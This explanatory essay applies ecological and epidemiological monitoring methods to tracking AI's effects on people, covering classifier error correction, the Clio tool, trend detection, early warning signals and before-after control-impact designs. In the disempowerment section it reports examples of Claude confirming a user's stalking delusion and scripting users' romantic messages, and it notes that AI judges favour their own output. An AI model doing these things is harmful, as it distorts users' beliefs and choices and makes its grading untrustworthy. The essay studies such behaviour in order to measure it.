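Funosas, Sebastián-González and colleagues (2026) have since assessed BirdNET across continents, biomes and species. According to a summary on the British Ornithologists' Union blog, better settings improve its performance, but it still varies widely among species and regions, so experts have to check the results. An apparent difference in bird life between two countries may therefore come from differences in how well BirdNET works in each. Giving each species its own threshold can partly correct for this. *A post-processing framework for assessing BirdNET identification accuracy and community composition* (2024) did so with a statistical model of the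 program's errors, and its estimates of the bird community were similar to those from point counts, in which a person stands in one spot and records every bird.

### Counting despite the mistakes

The calculation for the frog ponds assumed that surveyors never mistake another species for the frog. A classifier does make such mistakes, and the longer the recording, the more likely it is to contain at least one. Suppose a microphone runs for 30 days at a pond without frogs, and each day there is a 5% chance that the classifier reports one by mistake. The chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. An ecologist who counted every pond with a detection as occupied would therefore include most of the ponds without frogs.

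Some occupancy models allow for this by estimating both the daily chance of a detection at an occupied site and the daily chance of a false detection at an empty one. In the example, an empty pond will have one or two detections in 30 days. If the program detects frogs on 60% of days where they live, an occupied pond will have about 18, and the model can easily separate the two. Separating them is harder for a frog that rarely calls, because a few real calls look just like a few errors. The ecologist then needs some detections that a person has checked. Cole and colleagues checked 100 per species and included the results in their model.

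Ecologists sometimes want to know how much animals are calling as well as where they live. *All Thresholds Barred* (2024) proposes estimating call density, the share of short audio clips that contain a call, without setting a threshold on the classifier's scores. Counting the scores above a threshold is a poor substitute, because the count can change even if the amount of calling doesn't. For example, if leaves fall and sound carries better, the same calls may get higher scores.

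In outline, the researcher sorts all the recordings by score, listens to a sample from every band, including the lowest, and adds up the estimates. Suppose there are 100,000 three-second pieces:

| Score | Pieces | Share with a call in the checked sample | Estimated calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90,000 | 2% | 1,800 |
| Middle | 8,000 | 30% | 2,400 |
| High | 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 |

The total is 6,000 calls, a call density of 6%. Counting only the high scores would have missed 70% of the calls. The estimate is weakest in the low band, where a small error in the percentage is multiplied by 90,000 pieces. If the 2% came from 4 calls in a sample of 200, the band could plausibly hold from 700 to 4,500 calls.

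### Correcting a rate for known errors

Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and Rogan and Gladen published a simple correction in 1978. It uses two properties of a test or classifier. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. (Both words have a looser meaning when ecologists apply them to indicators.) The apparent prevalence, or share of all cases flagged, consists of correct flags and false ones:

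apparent prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Rearranging this, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* does step by step, gives the true rate:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, the classifier is as likely to flag a harmless case as a real one. The denominator is then zero, so no correction is possible.

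Suppose a company searches a million conversations for a kind of harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000, so there are 100 real cases. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.999. It flags 90 of the real cases, but it also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or about 1,000. Only 90 of the 1,090 flags are correct, so precision is 8%. If the harm occurred in 1 in 100 conversations, the same classifier would have a precision of 90%.

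The correction recovers the true rate:

(0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose the company updates its classifier and specificity falls to 0.998. The number of false flags doubles to about 2,000, and total flags rise from 1,090 to 2,090, although the conversations have not changed. Anyone who still used the old specificity in the formula would get a rate of 12 in 10,000, twelve times the true rate.

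To prevent such false trends, the company can run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations, or run the new one on conversations from earlier years. The second option requires keeping the old conversations, which may conflict with a promise to delete them.

The formula also requires a lot of labelling when the harm is rare. People would have to label about 380,000 harmless conversations to estimate the specificity to within 0.0001 either way, and that error would still be as large as the true rate of harm. Checking the flags takes much less work. If people read 500 of the 1,090 flagged conversations and find 41 real cases, about 8% of the flags are correct, and the full set contains somewhere between 65 and 120 real cases. To estimate how many cases the classifier missed, people still need to label a sample of unflagged conversations, preferably weighted towards those with higher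 scores, as in the call density method.

Errors also accumulate when a monitor follows the same people over time. A heavy user might have 1,000 conversations in a year. If the classifier's specificity is 0.999, 63% of heavy users who were never affected would be falsely flagged at least once that year.

### Reading conversations in bulk

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study what people do with Claude without employees reading their conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first summarises some aspect of each conversation, such as its topic. Clio converts the summaries into lists of numbers, which it uses to group similar summaries into clusters. A model then gives each cluster a title and description, and Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

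Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model leaves private details out of both the summaries and the cluster descriptions. The program then discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes descriptions that still contain private details. When Tamkin and colleagues audited the results from 5,000 conversations, they found no cluster with private information.

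In an accuracy test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but weaker evidence that it can detect subtler things, such as whether a user has become dependent. Artificial conversations may also be tidier than real ones.

Most classifiers find only what their designers thought of. An analyst can use Clio without deciding beforehand what to look for. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam, although no single conversation revealed the network. But Clio discards small clusters, so it may miss a new kind of harm that at first affects too few people to form a large enough cluster.

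### A week of conversations about love, spies and destiny

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for conversations that could disempower the user. By their definition, people are disempowered in a situation to the extent that they believe false things about it, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Losing a skill doesn't count unless people need the skill to avoid one of these.

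A transcript seldom reveals what somebody's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They looked for three kinds:

- reality distortion, for example when Claude confirms a user's belief that intelligence agencies are stalking them
- value judgement distortion, for example when a user lets Claude decide whether a partner is a bad person
- action distortion, for example when a user sends romantic messages that Claude has scripted word for word, down to how many hours to wait before replying

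The study used a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale.

The most common severe potential was for reality distortion, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development. There were signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted out of line with their values in 0.018%. Some of these users had sent a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it.

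To check the ratings behind these rates, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 labels. Opus matched 74% of these labels and was within one level on 96%. But an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one, which changes the headline figure. In a separate check, the screening step wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any scale.

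The base rate causes the same problem here as in the worked example. A rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly rated just 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce about 1,100 severe ratings. Fifty labelled conversations can't rule this out, because even if Opus had made no such mistake in any of them, the true error rate could be as high as 6%. The published margins of error cover only sampling error, not mistakes by Opus. Sharma and colleagues say that the rates are not precise. Their descriptions of the clusters leave little doubt that severe cases occur, but the true rate could be well below 0.076%, or somewhat above it if the classifiers missed many cases.

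Some of the mistakes were systematic. One scale meant to find users who treat Claude as an authority also picked up users who made Claude call *them* "Master".

### Did the problem grow in 2025?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had no random sample from earlier years. They looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which the company keeps for longer. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential increased, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

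The same classifiers were applied to every month, so an update to them can't have caused the rise. Their error rates could still have drifted if the conversations changed in style. To rule that out, people would have to label a sample from each period.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025, shortly before the sharp rise. But the increase took several months, and a new model would probably have caused a more sudden jump. A shift towards personal topics explains at most part of the increase, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

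The people who give ratings may also have changed. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 500 complaints about wrong answers and 20 cases of disempowerment potential, a rate of 2%. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100, the same 20 cases are now among 600 ratings, and the rate rises to 3.3%. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility but do not claim to know which explanation is right. A modest random sample of conversations from each month, kept with users' consent, would have removed this doubt.

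Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to others. A company that waited for complaints would therefore miss many of these conversations.

### When AI grades AI

In that study, Claude both took part in the conversations and graded them. A model that tends to mistake flattery for kindness when it replies to users may make the same error when it rates the replies.

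*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to AI judges. Its example is a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. This judge's raw scores are too high for poor chatbots and too low for good ones. If a chatbot improved from 50% to 90% correct, its raw score would rise only from 60% to 84%. Lee and colleagues recommend having people label a separate set of answers to measure the judge's errors, and reporting a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from that set. In one of their cases, about 200 labelled answers were enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

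*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can make estimates worse if a monitor measures the judge's errors on one chatbot and applies the result to another. Suppose two chatbots both give a harmful kind of reply 10% of the time. The judge catches 75% of the harmful replies from each, but it wrongly flags 5% of the first chatbot's harmless replies and 10% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes in a less familiar style. The judge therefore flags 12% of the first chatbot's replies and 16.5% of the second's. Correcting both rates with the errors measured on the first chatbot gives 10% and 16.4%, which widens the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 6.4, although the true rates are equal. A monitor would make the same mistake if it measured the judge's errors once and then used them to correct the rates for several generations of a chatbot.

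A judge may also favour work like its own. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. In the November 2026 round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This finding concerns the quality of work, and a model might still recognise a harmful conversation with a model from its own family. But it is a good reason not to leave the checking to the same family of models. A judge from another company would help somewhat, though it may miss some of the same problems if it was trained on similar text. People would still need to label new samples whenever the judge or the chatbot changes.

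### The ozone readings that looked wrong

A well-known story about software that discarded a warning concerns the ozone over Antarctica, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In May 1985, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen steeply in the southern spring. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, but NASA had published nothing about the loss.

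The usual explanation is that NASA had programmed its computer to ignore readings outside the expected range, and found the low values only when it went back to the data after Farman's discovery. This version appears in *OZ6. The Loss of '84 and the Surprise of '85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science.

Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on ozone measurement at NASA, give a different account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). The program estimated ozone by comparing the satellite's readings with 21 standard atmospheric profiles, whose ozone totals ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units. (At sea-level pressure, 200 units of ozone would make a layer 2 mm thick.) The program couldn't reliably handle values far outside that range, so it flagged them as suspect but did not delete them.

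Slow computers had delayed processing, so NASA didn't reach the October 1983 data until June 1984. According to Bhartia and McPeters, the staff noticed the mass of flagged values within hours. They ruled out a fault in the satellite and looked for a ground measurement to compare. The South Pole station had reported a normal amount of ozone, about twice the satellite's figure. Gavin Schmidt (2017) writes in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* that the station's figures were wrong because it had used the wrong channels on its instrument. Correct data from the South Pole arrived in October 1984 and agreed with the satellite. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, and Farman's paper came out in between.

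Farman gave a less kind account in an interview quoted in the comments below Schmidt's article, saying that NASA had flagged about 70% of that October's data and nobody was looking. Bhartia and McPeters have an interest in defending their own team's reputation, but the December 1984 summary supports their main point, that NASA knew of the low values before Farman published. NASA had an even earlier chance to confirm the low readings in October 1983, when Farman's colleague Jonathan Shanklin wrote to ask whether satellites could do so, but his letter went to a centre that didn't run the satellite instruments.

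The filter delayed the discovery, but bad reference data and poor communication delayed it more. The flags also helped, because a sudden increase in suspect values was a sign that something had changed. A company that monitors conversations could use its filters in the same way, by publishing how many conversations each filter removes every month and having people examine a sample of the removed conversations. In the disempowerment study, the screening step removed 93% of the conversations, and a new kind of harm could easily be among them. Human labels can also be wrong, as the South Pole figures were, so when a classifier and a person disagree, a second person should label the case independently.

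### Birds that AI repainted

The satellite's readings in the ozone case were genuine, but AI has begun to alter the evidence in the databases of wildlife photographs that ecologists use. Digital Camera World's *Wildlife photographers' "obsession" with image quality could be detrimental to birding research* describes a report from Brazil of a red-winged blackbird, a North American species. The bird was actually an epaulet oriole, which is common there. The photographer had used an AI tool to improve the picture, and the tool had removed the yellow from the plumage.

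Lees and colleagues (2026) recreated the error for a commentary on the threat to such databases. According to the Australian science site Particle, they gave Google's Gemini a picture of a South American oriole and asked Gemini to improve it. The new version seemed to have a flash of red on the wing, and they thought the image could fool an expert or a classifier.

Researchers have found several hundred suspect images in three databases, according to The Next Web, but many others probably went unnoticed. Complete fabrications are rarer than "enhanced" photographs, whose owners usually mean no harm. One of the databases, iNaturalist, holds more than 610 million images, so even 10,000 altered ones would hardly affect an estimate for a common bird. They could badly distort the estimate for a rare one, because a few false records matter when there are only a few true ones. The Brazilian blackbird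 alone would have extended the known range of its species. The same problem applies to rare conversations.

The errors can also spread to the classifiers. eBird says that the photographs and sounds in its archive, the Macaulay Library, are used to train the identification tools in its Merlin app. If an oriole mislabelled as a blackbird enters the training data, the next version of the app may be slightly more likely to misidentify other orioles as blackbirds. eBird therefore warns in its policy that images processed in this way are not reliable documentation.

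The same contamination can affect monitoring of AI's effects on people. Someone answering a survey about loneliness may have a chatbot write the reply, and a person hired to label conversations may have a chatbot do it. Automated accounts like those that Clio exposed may also appear in the logs as users. In each case, AI output replaces evidence about people. Supervised tests and in-person interviews are much harder to contaminate. Just as a photograph database can ask for the original camera file, a survey could ask a small random group of respondents to answer again by telephone.

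## Telling a slow trend from noise

Readings vary from month to month even when the evidence is genuine and the classifier never changes. A class may do badly on a test because several pupils have flu, and one wet spring can kill many young birds. Anyone following such a series has to decide whether a run of falling values is the start of a decline or only noise, the variation that would occur without any trend.

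An analyst can report a trend that doesn't exist (a false positive) or miss a real one. By convention, most researchers accept a 5% risk of a false positive and call a trend that meets this standard statistically significant. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a trend of a given size if it exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. A programme with 30% power will miss a real decline of that size seven times out of ten, so a report that it "found no decline" is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

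### How long ecologists have to wait

White (2019), in *Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends*, estimated how many years of monitoring it takes to detect a trend in each of 822 populations of vertebrates, mostly birds. Each record covered at least 35 years without a gap. White took every possible run of consecutive years from each record. A 35-year record, for example, supplied 34 runs of two years and 26 runs of ten years. White fitted a straight line to each run and calculated the share of runs of each length that had a statistically significant slope. White defined the minimum time for a population as the shortest length at which this share reached 80%.

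The minimum averaged 15.9 years. It was at least ten years for 72% of the populations and at least twenty for 30.7%. It varied so much between populations that White advises against any fixed rule. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, for example, can list a species as vulnerable after a 30% decline over ten years or three generations. That period was longer than necessary for many of the populations and too short for others.

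Detecting a trend takes longer when the trend is weak or the numbers fluctuate a lot. The time needed also depends on autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring values in a series to resemble each other. After a hard winter kills many birds, counts may stay low for several years while the population recovers. Those low counts can look like a long-term decline, and each adds less information than an independent reading would.

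Autocorrelation should therefore increase the number of years needed to detect a trend, yet White's populations with strong autocorrelation needed fewer. The method probably explains this. A steady trend makes neighbouring years alike, and a straight-line test that ignores autocorrelation tends to register a temporary run of low values as a trend, so some of White's shorter estimates may be too low.

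A monitoring programme needs more than statistical power. Seavy and Reynolds (2007), in *Is statistical power to detect trends a good assessment of population monitoring?*, examined counts of red-tailed tropicbirds, a Hawaiian seabird, and found 80% to 100% power to detect a 50% decline over ten years, depending on their assumptions. They recommended that monitoring standards also cover random sampling, bias and detection probability. White agrees that power should not be the only criterion, but points out that trends in most populations are harder to detect than in the tropicbirds. A 50% decline in ten years is also a very large change to use as a test. Still, Seavy and Reynolds are right to add the other standards, because high power doesn't correct a biased sample, such as bird counts made only along roads.

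### A formula for the wait

Planners need an estimate of the wait before they have decades of data. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for monthly measurements:

years = [(3.3 × noise / trend) × √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))]^(2/3)

The noise is the standard deviation of the monthly values after removing the trend and the seasonal cycle. The trend is the change per year, in the same units, and φ is the autocorrelation between consecutive months, where 0 means none.

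The formula follows from the uncertainty of a fitted slope. A longer record contains more readings and spreads them over more time, so the standard error of the slope is inversely proportional to the number of years to the power 3/2. Weatherhead and colleagues count a trend as real if the estimated slope is more than two standard errors from zero. Because the estimate varies by chance, the true slope has to be about 3.3 standard errors from zero for the estimate to pass that test 90% of the time. Solving for the number of years gives the formula.

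Suppose a panel of people takes a skill test without AI every month. Their average score is falling by 0.5 points a year, with noise of 2 points and an autocorrelation of 0.3. Detecting the decline would take [(3.3 × 2 / 0.5) × √(1.3 / 0.7)]^(2/3), or about 6.9 years. By then the average would have dropped by 3.4 points.

If the score falls by only 0.25 points a year, the wait is 10.9 years. Halving the trend always multiplies the wait by 1.59. For a fall of 0.5 points a year, accepting White's 80% power instead of 90% would reduce the wait from 6.9 years to 6.2. An analyst who ignored the autocorrelation would expect to need only 5.6 years and would report false trends more often than the intended 5%.

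Frequent testing matters too. With one test a year and the same 2 points of noise, the panel would need about 13 tests to detect the half-point decline. To detect it as quickly as monthly tests would, yearly tests would have to be much more precise, for example by including more people.

These figures look more exact than they are, because a planner has to estimate the autocorrelation from early data. For ozone measurements at Tateno in Japan, the formula gives a wait of 13.6 years. If the planner estimated the autocorrelation from only two years of data, the true wait could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 20 years.

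### A new test halfway through

Over such long periods, somebody will probably replace the test, move it to a computer or change how examiners mark it. Like a classifier update, this can cause a sudden step in the scores that an analyst mistakes for part of a trend. Weatherhead and colleagues calculate the size of this error. Suppose a new, easier version of the skill test, introduced halfway through a seven-year record, raises every score by 2 points. If the analyst ignores the change, the fitted slope will be too high by about 0.43 points a year, which hides most of the half-point decline.

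The analyst can instead estimate the size of the step along with the trend. This removes the error but takes more data, because a drop in scores could come from either the step or the trend. A step in the middle of the record increases the time needed to detect the trend from 6.9 years to about 11. Using the old and new tests side by side for a while gives a separate estimate of the step and removes much of that extra time.

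### AI models change faster than trends appear

The suspected cause will also change during the wait. Between the start of 2026 and 22 September, Anthropic released eight flagship models and OpenAI six, or one every 19 days on average between them, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 came out about two months apart. At this pace, the two companies would release about 130 flagship models in the 6.9 years before the panel could expect to detect its half-point decline.

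*Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reports that, in data from the cloud company Vercel, models have a half-life of six weeks and most AI traffic runs on models less than two months old. Vercel's customers are largely software developers, who probably change models sooner than a school or clinic would.

New models can also change what people do with AI. The programmer Simon Willison describes three jumps in the abilities of models and coding agents within a year (*Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, 2026). Before Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, he had to correct the coding agent too often to use it every day. With the new model, the first result was generally right. Correcting an agent's code gives a programmer some practice at finding faults, while accepting correct code gives much less. An hour with a coding agent may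 therefore affect skill differently in 2026 than in 2025.

A trend over several years can show the combined effect of using a succession of models, though not the effect of any single one. The combined effect is what matters if people are slowly losing a skill. But the formula assumes a steady trend. If scores fell for three years and then rose for three because newer assistants explained their work better, a straight line might show almost no change. The analyst should also test for changes in slope, although this takes more data. The panel should record how much of each task people delegate, as well as which model they use, because nobody could estimate a separate effect for each of 130 models.

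### Shortening the wait

Adding sites shortens the wait to detect a trend, but with diminishing returns. If the noise at each site is independent, quadrupling the number of sites halves the noise in the average and cuts the panel's wait from 6.9 to 4.3 years. Halving the wait would take eight times as many sites.

Some noise affects every site at once. If the March test is unusually hard, scores will fall at all the schools, and adding schools won't help. Bird counts have a similar limit. *Statistical power for detecting trends with applications to seabird monitoring* (Hatch, 2003) found that about half of the unexplained variation in seabird counts came from differences between days within a year and half from differences between years. Counting birds on more days each year can remove only the first half. If the noise in the skill test split the same way, even perfect measurement within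 each year would shorten the wait only to about 5.4 years.

A paired design can remove shared noise. The researchers also give the same test in the same months to a group that uses little AI, and track the difference between the two groups' averages. A hard test in March then lowers both averages and leaves the difference unchanged. If the noise in the two groups is correlated at 0.8, the noise in the difference is 1.3 points instead of 2, and the wait falls to about 5.1 years. But if the correlation is below 0.5, subtracting one average from the other adds more noise than it removes.

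The researchers can also look for a stronger trend by studying people whose exposure differs more. If the average person loses half a point a year but heavy users lose a whole point, a panel of heavy users with the same noise would need only 4.3 years to detect the trend. The result would apply to heavy users, who may differ from other people in many ways.

The best place to look depends on both the noise and the expected trend. Weatherhead and colleagues compared American stations that measured ultraviolet radiation. Tucson had less noise than Minneapolis, so a change of 5% per decade would take 16 years to detect there and 19 in Minneapolis. But past ozone losses implied a larger increase in radiation at Minneapolis, so the expected trend would take 27 years to detect there and 30 in Tucson. Likewise, a less important indicator might reveal a change sooner if it has little noise.

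### Watching twenty indicators at once

Researchers who don't know what harm to expect will want to follow many indicators. Suppose they follow 20, none of which has a real trend. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. So a report that chatbots had weakened mental arithmetic would be weak evidence if the researchers had also tested 19 other skills and didn't mention them.

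The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk of a false positive by the number of indicators. With 20 indicators, the threshold for each is 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%. This also lengthens the wait, because a slope has to be about three standard errors from zero instead of two. The 3.3 in the formula becomes 4.3, and the panel needs 8.2 years instead of 6.9.

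Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict method in 1995. The analyst sorts the indicators by p-value, the probability that noise alone would produce a trend at least as strong, from smallest to largest, and compares each p-value with its rank times 0.0025. Suppose the five smallest are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for the first five are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125, so the analyst reports four trends. The analyst would have reported only one with the Bonferroni correction and five with no correction. The method keeps the expected share of false trends among those reported at or below 5%. That suits a first search, because researchers can follow up the four candidates and discard any false ones.

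A monitor could also name one or two main indicators in advance and treat the others as exploratory. It should fix the dates of its analyses too, because testing a growing record every January until something becomes significant makes a false positive more likely, even with a single indicator.

### Warning signs of a sudden change

The trends described so far are gradual, but slow pressure can also end in an abrupt change. A clear lake may absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for years with little visible effect, then turn murky within a season. Plants on the lake bed keep the water clear, and they need clear water to grow. Once the water is too murky for them, they die and it becomes murkier still. The level of pressure at which such a system shifts to a different state is called a tipping point. After the shift, reducing the fertiliser to its earlier level may not restore the lake.

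Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, describe a sign that may appear before the shift, called critical slowing down. Far from a tipping point, a lake recovers quickly from a small disturbance such as a storm. As the forces that stabilise it weaken, it recovers more slowly, much as a ball takes longer to settle in a shallow bowl than in a deep one.

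Researchers can seldom disturb a whole lake to time its recovery, but they can look for traces of slowing down in ordinary measurements. Suppose a share α of any disturbance remains after a month, and a new random disturbance arrives every month:

next deviation = α × present deviation + new disturbance

The autocorrelation of this series is α, and its variance is the variance of the disturbances divided by 1 − α². If α rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance becomes about four times as large, although the disturbances are no stronger. Rising autocorrelation and rising variance are therefore the usual early warning signals, and they can appear while the average has hardly moved.

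*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) tested this on a whole lake. Over three years, the researchers gradually added top predators to destabilise the food web, while monitoring a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. The experiment supports the theory, but the researchers knew which lake they were pushing and in which direction.

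Results from ordinary monitoring are much worse. Gsell and colleagues (2016) examined five freshwater ecosystems with known abrupt shifts. Some warning signals appeared years before the shift, but their reliability varied and they often conflicted. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) also included stable cases, which are needed to measure false alarms. It used plankton records from nine lakes, with 44 series that led up to a critical transition, the kind of shift the theory describes, and 242 that did not.

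Most of the signals did no better than chance, even though O'Brien and colleagues had prepared the data in the way that favoured each method. The best method, which combined several kinds of plankton, was right 59% of the time with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but the margins of error for both figures included 50%. A machine-learning model was right about 41% of the time. One version of it detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data but also raised false alarms for 80% of the other series. If one lake in ten were approaching a transition, only 11% of that version's alarms would be correct.

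The trouble was partly that few of the abrupt changes were critical transitions. A lake can also change suddenly because its surroundings do, and in that case there is no reason to expect slowing down beforehand.

Published studies report more success with these signals than O'Brien's test did, but O'Brien's test is more informative about how the signals would perform in practice because it counted false alarms. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, reviewed 229 papers that applied the signals to real data. About 68% reported success and 3% reported failure. Dakos and colleagues caution that most of the studies looked back at shifts that had already happened, and that journals tend to reject negative results.

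Recent theoretical work gives further reasons for caution about early warning signals. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, simulated an ocean current under slowly increasing pressure. In one version the current collapsed at a tipping point, and in the other it changed smoothly and reversibly. Autocorrelation and variance, the usual warning signals, rose significantly in both. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, review the opposite failure, in which a shift comes without the usual warning. A large random shock can trigger the shift early, or conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up. In some models, the system even recovers from disturbances faster before the shift. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend treating the signals as rough evidence of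 declining stability, not as predictions of collapse.

### Could social data support early warnings?

Some effects of AI could involve a feedback like the one in the lake. For example, if users of a website where programmers answer each other's questions turn to chatbots, fewer questions would appear, so experts would visit less often. Answers would then take longer, which would drive more people to chatbots. Such a site might decline slowly for years and then empty quickly. It would also have daily records and frequent small disturbances, such as public holidays, so an analyst could measure how long activity takes to return to normal after each one.

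Even in this favourable case, the theory may not apply, because it assumes that the pressure grows slowly compared with the speed at which the system recovers, and chatbots can improve sharply within months. Relative variation can also rise simply because a site is shrinking, with or without a tipping point. If people post independently, a site with 10,000 posts a day will typically vary by about 1% from day to day, and one with 100 posts a day by about 10%.

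Changes in data collection can also create false signals. Rietkerk and colleagues show that averaging over a growing number of series can raise autocorrelation, as might happen when a company samples more conversations each year. Better instruments also raise autocorrelation, because they remove random error. Dakos and colleagues suggest checking whether variance falls as autocorrelation rises, which would point to better measurement rather than critical slowing down.

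Records of most slow side effects are far too short for early warning signals to be useful. With ten yearly skill tests, the margin of error on the autocorrelation is about 0.6 either way, so an analyst could barely distinguish 0.3 from 0.9. Nobody has shown that unaided skill or the hiring of beginners has a tipping point. Early warning signals might be worth exploring on a few busy websites with long, consistent records, but a public body shouldn't rely on them to detect harm from AI or take their absence as a sign of safety.

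## Comparing exposed and unexposed groups

A seven-year decline in a panel's skill scores may have little to do with AI. Schools may have changed what they teach, or pupils may be sleeping less. To estimate AI's share of the decline, researchers need the counterfactual, which is what the scores would have been without AI. They usually approximate it by measuring similar people who don't use AI.

### Four numbers, three answers

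Suppose a group of people averages 70 points on an unaided skill test before they start using AI, and 64 points two years later. A control group that doesn't use AI averages 71 at first and 69 two years later. The estimated effect of AI depends on which of these numbers the researchers have.

| Design | What the researchers compare | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| After only | Nothing, because they have only the exposed group's later score | None |
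| Before-after | The exposed group's later and earlier scores | 64 − 70 = −6 |
| Control-impact | The later scores of the two groups | 64 − 69 = −5 |
| Before-after control-impact (BACI) | The changes in the two groups | (64 − 70) − (69 − 71) = −4 |

The before-after estimate of AI's effect includes 2 points that the control group also lost, and the control-impact estimate includes the 1 point by which the exposed group was already behind. BACI removes both errors. Ecologists use it to study the effects of things like dams and ploughing, and economists call the same calculation difference-in-differences.

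A randomised experiment is stronger still, because it assigns AI use at random. Any differences between the groups at the start, including ones nobody thought to measure, are then due to chance, and the margin of error accounts for them. Measuring both groups beforehand can make the estimate more precise.

BACI needs more data than the simpler designs because it combines four averages, each with its own sampling error. If each average comes from different people and has a standard error of 1 point, the BACI estimate has a standard error of 2 points, so an effect of −4 points is only just significant. The before-after and control-impact estimates have a smaller standard error, 1.4 points, but they measure the wrong quantity. Testing the same people both times reduces the error of the BACI estimate.

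### The parallel-trends assumption

BACI assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI the exposed group would have changed by the same amount as the control group. Researchers can't check this directly because they can't observe the exposed group over the same period without AI.

The assumption fails if the groups were already moving apart. If the exposed group had been losing 3 points more than the control group in every earlier two-year period, AI would account for only 1 of the 4 points. Researchers check for this by measuring both groups several times before the exposure begins. Similar earlier trends are reassuring, but noisy tests can hide a difference, and trends that were parallel for years can still separate for reasons other than AI. For example, a firm that buys an AI system may cut its training budget in the same year. Ecologists prefer several control sites and several exposed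 ones so that one local event can't determine the result.

People may also start using AI because of a bad result. A pupil who turns to a chatbot after an unusually poor test will probably do better next time anyway, which could hide some harm from the chatbot. BACI estimates also depend on whether change is measured in points or as a proportion. If one group falls from 80 points to 72 and another from 40 to 36, both have lost a tenth, but BACI applied to the points shows an extra loss of 4 in the first group.

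For slow effects, the length of the study matters too. *Cautions on using the Before-After-Control-Impact design in environmental effects monitoring programs* reports nine years of results from one BACI study. The full design detected effects that before-after and control-impact comparisons of the same data missed. But its conclusions depended on which years after the impact were included, so stopping a BACI study early can change its conclusions.

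### How far the simple designs go wrong

In *Simple study designs in ecology produce inaccurate estimates of biodiversity responses*, Christie and colleagues (2019) used realistic values from 47 ecological datasets to simulate an event that suddenly changes the density of an animal population. They counted how often each design's estimate had the right direction and was within 30% of the true effect. Before-after control-impact (BACI) designs succeeded 2.9 to 4.2 times as often as before-after, 3.2 to 4.6 times as often as control-impact and 7.1 to 10.1 times as often as after-only. Larger samples brought BACI estimates closer to the true effect, but estimates from the simpler designs only clustered more tightly around a wrong value.

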